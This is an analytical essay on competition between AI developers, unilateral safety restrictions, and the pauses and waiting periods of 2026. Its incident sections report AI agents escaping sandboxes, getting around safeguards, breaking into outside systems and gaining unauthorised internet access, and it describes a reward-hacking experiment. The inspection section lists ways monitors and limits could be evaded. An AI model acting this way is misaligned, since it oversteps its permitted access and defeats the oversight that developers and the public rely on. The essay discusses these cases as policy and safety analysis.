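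A state that is behind gambles if it badly wants to avoid losing and its weaker technology has a reasonable chance of winning, and the race then becomes safer as it catches up. If it only moderately wants to avoid losing, or its technology has little chance of winning, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes.

If a leader restricts itself and loses its lead, the overall risk could therefore fall or rise. A desperate competitor may take fewer risks once the race is close, but one that had almost given up may start to compete harder. If a developer that was level with its competitors restricts itself and falls behind, it would become the kind of capable laggard that is dangerous in the model, except that it has chosen caution and may keep to it.

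Easing the trade-off between safety and performance can increase the overall risk. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most capable versions if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back. Above 20%, neither has to deploy its most capable version. Safety research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because it would make the states willing to use the technology.

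Slower safety research can lower the overall risk, but only while competitors are holding back. In that case, a partial improvement in safety may persuade them to deploy agents they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. If they already deploy their most capable systems, better safety reduces the risk, and slowing safety research does harm. Stafford and colleagues find that the second case is more likely when enmity is high.

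Their model gives both states the same fixed chance of learning more in each round, so it doesn't cover a restriction that slows one state's research. Slower learning would delay the point at which someone masters the technology, leaving more time for someone to gamble. Suppose both states are one level short of mastery and each has a 25% chance of reaching it in a given round. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 44%. If a restriction cuts one state's chance to 15%, that figure falls to about 36%.

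### Does optional caution hand the lead to reckless developers?

Optional safety measures may change who leads, because careful developers adopt them and slow down while reckless ones ignore them. The faster developers then attract more investment and use their better AI systems to speed up their research, so the gap grows. Safety researchers who discover another worthwhile precaution that slows development could therefore unintentionally help a more reckless developer take the lead.

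An invented example shows when a unilateral restriction lowers the overall risk. Three developers have an equal chance of building a dangerous AI first, and only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the most careful developer wins, 10% if the middle one wins and 20% if the most reckless one wins, so the overall risk is 11.7%. A restriction cuts the risk from a developer's win to 40% of its former level, but it also lowers that developer's chance of winning from a third to a fifth. The other two developers split the lost chance equally.

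| Developer that restricts itself | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7% |
| The most careful | 12.4% |
| The middle one | 10.8% |
| The most reckless | 7.6% |

The restriction therefore helps least when the most careful developer adopts it, though that developer is also the most likely to do so. In this example, the restriction lowers the overall risk only if that developer keeps more than about a 26% chance of winning.

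The argument is weaker if any developer can cause a catastrophe, even one that comes second. Treating the same three figures as independent risks gives an overall risk of 31.6%. If the most careful developer cuts its own risk from 5% to 2%, the overall risk falls to 29.4%, as long as the others don't become more dangerous.

A safety measure also needn't slow a developer much. Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that a developer could reserve expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. Even if those agents cost ten times as much, using them for 1% of otherwise equal tasks would raise the total cost by only 9%. A developer can likewise cap running time only on selected projects. A selective cap offers less protection against an agent with a hidden long-term goal, because the agent might act on that goal during a task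 that nobody thought was dangerous.

Competitors may also copy a careful developer. Anthropic reports that within months after it announced a policy for managing catastrophic risks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and that governments later began to require such policies. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have followed. This is evidence of imitation, but a developer gives up far less by publishing a policy than by accepting slower research.

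Restraint may be a more credible signal of concern about risk when it requires a sacrifice. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund accept its argument that one company can't solve the problem alone, and they already doubted that it would pause. But they think a pause would have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. They don't expect a report that admits to unacceptable risk while justifying deployment to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

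A developer could make its restriction depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic's older policy started with strict safeguards, which the company could relax if competitors didn't have similar ones. Its newer policy starts with weaker safeguards, which the company strengthens if others do so or if it has a clear lead. A short-horizon restriction that follows the newer approach would avoid most of the competitive loss, but it would protect nobody while each developer waited for the others.

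Making a restriction conditional can also discourage honesty. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that its systems had reached a dangerous level, because that would have triggered expensive safeguards. Similarly, a developer that restricts its agents only after finding signs of scheming would have a reason not to look hard for those signs.

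Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can use the argument about reckless leaders to justify continuing at full speed. If all three developers in the example thought they were the most careful, none would restrict itself, although only one of them would be right. Williams and Freund conclude that a company that sees the problem as one of collective action should push harder for regulation. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* instead suggests offering cheaper computing power to developers that pass a safety audit. A careful developer could then recover some of the speed it loses by being cautious.

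## What happened when developers restricted their own systems in 2026?

No developer has publicly adopted a general short-horizon restriction. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their agents or training runs, and Anthropic later restricted how it uses its newest models in research. These cases are only partly comparable, because neither company limited its agents to short tasks.

### A long-horizon model withdrawn and returned

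The closest analogue is OpenAI's decision to withdraw access to an internal model that it designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw it look for ways around safeguards. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when a safeguard blocked them, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI withdrew access because its existing tests had not caught this behaviour.

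OpenAI responded by building new tests from the failures it had seen and adding a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked. It did not shorten the model's tasks. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This evidence is modest because the model did not always repeat its original behaviour in the replays.

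Limited access resumed several weeks before OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026. OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted or how much research the company lost. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it so that it interrupts legitimate work less often.

A cap on running time would have given only partial protection. In one incident the model took about an hour to find a way out of its restricted environment, so a two-hour cap would not have stopped it. But OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, which is a reason to prefer short runs even if no system is scheming. OpenAI chose to train the model to retain them better.

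### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from doing research work that involved running code or using tools with possible internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller-scale training and tests continued.

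OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved projects to more secure environments. This resembles a limit that falls mainly on capabilities research, although safety projects still had to meet the new security rules before resuming.

OpenAI said the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If OpenAI bought no extra chips, it could therefore run about 83% as much monitored work as before. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in an earlier example, research would keep about 91% of its speed, so monitoring would slow it less than a cap on task length that preserves only 80%.

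According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI had also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its next model, but it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The large run was for future versions of Astra, so any disadvantage from holding it back would appear in later models.

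Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that developers need to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which is different from accepting a fixed delay. The article also raises doubts about whether such efforts will last under market pressure. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release". She asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight, according to the technology site tbreak.

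OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. Both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed with internet access barred.

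Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. In August, however, both companies were holding back some of their own training at around the same time. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, which is too short to show whether a competitor gained ground because of them. A permanent restriction that retained 80% of a developer's normal rate of progress would set it back about 73 days every year.

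### Anthropic's pauses and delays

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In response, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks and the program that scores them. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitoring program.

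In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month because its staff could not deal with faults as fast as its automatic checks found them. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new product features. These figures give some idea of the staff time involved, but Anthropic published no estimate of the research it lost.

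In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations, the trained model broke out of restricted environments and attacked outside systems to get a higher score. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models behaved as badly. Anthropic concluded that rewarding a lot of cheating can make a model willing to take a long series of harmful actions to complete a task.

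This result complicates the case for short episodes, because a system that optimizes only for its score can still be dangerous if the environment rewards cheating. Short-sighted training such as MONA does not help if the system can cheat the scoring program in a single step, so a developer would still have to fix its environments.

Anthropic slowed down again in the autumn, although no incident had prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

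Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to follow, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The delay therefore came with more staff for safety research, whereas a limit on all research agents would slow that research.

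Estimates of what the delay achieved differ greatly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate that Lifland (2026) considers slightly too low in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The gap is understandable because research and other training continue while one pretraining run waits, so a six-week delay to that run does not mean a six-week delay to the frontier.

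Customers also kept receiving new models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The post also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, but accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

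### How developers treat competition in their policies

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also notes. Anthropic's stated reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. Any decision to pause now depends partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors.

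The policy's text changed less than many people thought, because the older version already made an exception for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. But readers could easily have taken the old policy as a promise to stop regardless of what anyone else did, and the new wording rules out that reading.

Making a pause depend on having a lead follows the logic of the cross-developer comparison, but if two developers are level and both have this policy, neither is required to stop, even if both consider the next model too dangerous. Each company also has to estimate its own lead, which depends partly on competitors' unreleased models that it can't see.

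Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every competitor did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". Anthropic has since paused training environments in August and postponed pretraining in November without waiting for a matching promise from competitors. Those steps were short, however, and the company remained free to end them.

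Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can do more to draw others towards good safety practices, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead. According to Tech Trenches, one example is that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei thought had probably lost it much of a lead of several months.

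In its posts about its August pause, OpenAI made the return to training depend on the state of its safeguards and set no condition about competitors. This avoids having to measure a lead, but the company alone decides when the safeguards are good enough.

### A waiting period for new models

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a restriction on research agents. Once it has finished training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model in capabilities research. The wait does not apply to work on safety, security or alignment, and Anthropic calls the restriction an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full.

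Anthropic's rule comes closest of any 2026 measure to limiting only capabilities research. Safety researchers can use each new model two weeks before capabilities researchers, so the rule does not directly slow safety research. Anthropic still has to decide which projects qualify for the exemption.

As with any exemption for safety research, an undetected scheming model could work on the exempt projects. Two weeks of testing might expose the model before it helps build its successor, unless it also helped design the tests.

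Lifland estimates that applying the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei recommends that a law require 60 to 90 days, which in Lifland's model would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These delays are medians of wide ranges and depend on an uncertain forecast of how fast AI will improve.

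Häggström thinks a 14-day waiting period is hopelessly short. In his scenario with six more generations of models, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days, and he wants developers to stop instead. Lifland also wants a longer period, but he sees some value in practising the method while the sacrifice is small. That seems a fair reason for a short trial, provided that Anthropic publishes how the trial affected its research speed.

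### Can developers share a restriction?

A rule that applied to all developers would remove much of the difference between the two comparisons, because competitors' capabilities research would slow too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI research, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

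Amodei published a plan with three steps on 12 September:

- Companies give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
- Democratic governments and industry work together to control the pace of AI.
- The United States seeks coordination with China on safety, while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. White found in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that governments were less united.

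The agreement went furthest on admitting evaluators, the one step a developer can take alone and without slowing down. Only the other two steps would affect an unrestricted competitor, and they require competitors and governments to act.

On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Their pledges included working with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The US government also agreed to set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. But at the end of November, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported that there were no new laws or real enforcement.

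The companies' leaders then called for restrictions that would cover other developers too. Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also impose the waiting period on every frontier developer and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each developer would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold.

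David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out rivals. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that companies with many small custom models can't. The objection is stronger against audits and paperwork than against a waiting period, which would mainly delay the companies at the frontier. But small models can also be dangerous, so a law that exempted all of them would miss some dangerous models.

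Even a rule for the whole American industry would not bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have proved, and benefit from published or leaked ideas. Limits on computing power or automated research would therefore shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

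This weakens the assumption that a competitor keeps its pace whatever the leader does. The argument applies best to a competitor that relies heavily on the leader's results, and less well to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are close to each other and do much of their own frontier research.

Lifland is still not convinced that a national slowdown would be enough. He expects that people will need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, far longer than the American lead over China, so he favours pausing soon and then negotiating an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are large, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. They disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is, and none of the pauses of 2026 lasted long enough to test that.

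### What an outsider would have to observe

A shared short-horizon restriction would work only if competitors could trust each other to keep it. An outsider could learn very little from electricity use and the number of chips, because a hundred two-hour tasks can use as much computing power as one two-hundred-hour task. An inspector would have to look inside the company and would need different evidence for each kind of limit.

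| Rule | Evidence an inspector would need | A breach that could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Short training episodes | The training code, the length of every environment, and how the algorithm assigns credit for rewards | Training rewards plans that extend beyond the official episode |
| Cap on running time | Start and stop times for every agent, matched against the use of chips | A new agent continues the previous one's project |
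| No memory between tasks | Every file and message that a new agent can read | An agent leaves notes in program code or shared results |

A limit measured in hours of human work would be harder to check than one measured in running time. The inspector and the developer would have to agree on how long a person would take to do each job. They could use an AI classifier to estimate this, as OpenAI does in its own measurements, but a developer that wanted to evade the limit would have a reason to choose a classifier that gives low estimates.

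The records must also be complete. Suppose a cluster supplied a million chip-hours in a month and the developer's logs account for 970,000. If one agent needs one chip, the missing 30,000 chip-hours could have kept about 41 agents running all month. Real agents share chips in more complicated ways, but the example shows why an inspector should compare the logs with an independent record of computing power.

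A program could check the running time of every recorded session, but someone would have to judge whether separate sessions form one long project, so the inspector would probably examine only a sample. If 1% of sessions broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only ten sessions in 30,000 broke it, a sample of that size would include one less than 10% of the time. Sampling can therefore reveal a common practice but may easily miss a few secret long-horizon projects, which could be enough to give a competitor an advantage.

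Developers can also break their own rules by accident. Anthropic tries hard not to reward or penalise a model's written reasoning during training, because doing so may teach the model to hide its thinking. It found that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to do this anyway. A limit on episode length could fail in the same way, so an inspector should test the training system and not rely on the written policy.

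Embedded evaluators are the most promising source of evidence that a developer's limit is in force. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Evaluators can see commercially sensitive records and publish only their conclusions, so a competitor could learn that a limit was in force without learning how the developer trains its models.

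In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that evaluators have the access the companies promised, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a developer could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without following its spirit. Anthropic already has separate safety frameworks for its own policy and for SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

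METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

Neither the White House accord, as Anthropic describes it, nor Amodei's proposed law limits task length. The accord's pledge on auditors could help verify such a limit if developers adopted one. The proposed waiting period would be easier to verify than a task-length limit, since an evaluator would only need to know when training ended and which projects used the model in the following weeks. But once the period ended, capabilities researchers could run the model on tasks of any length.
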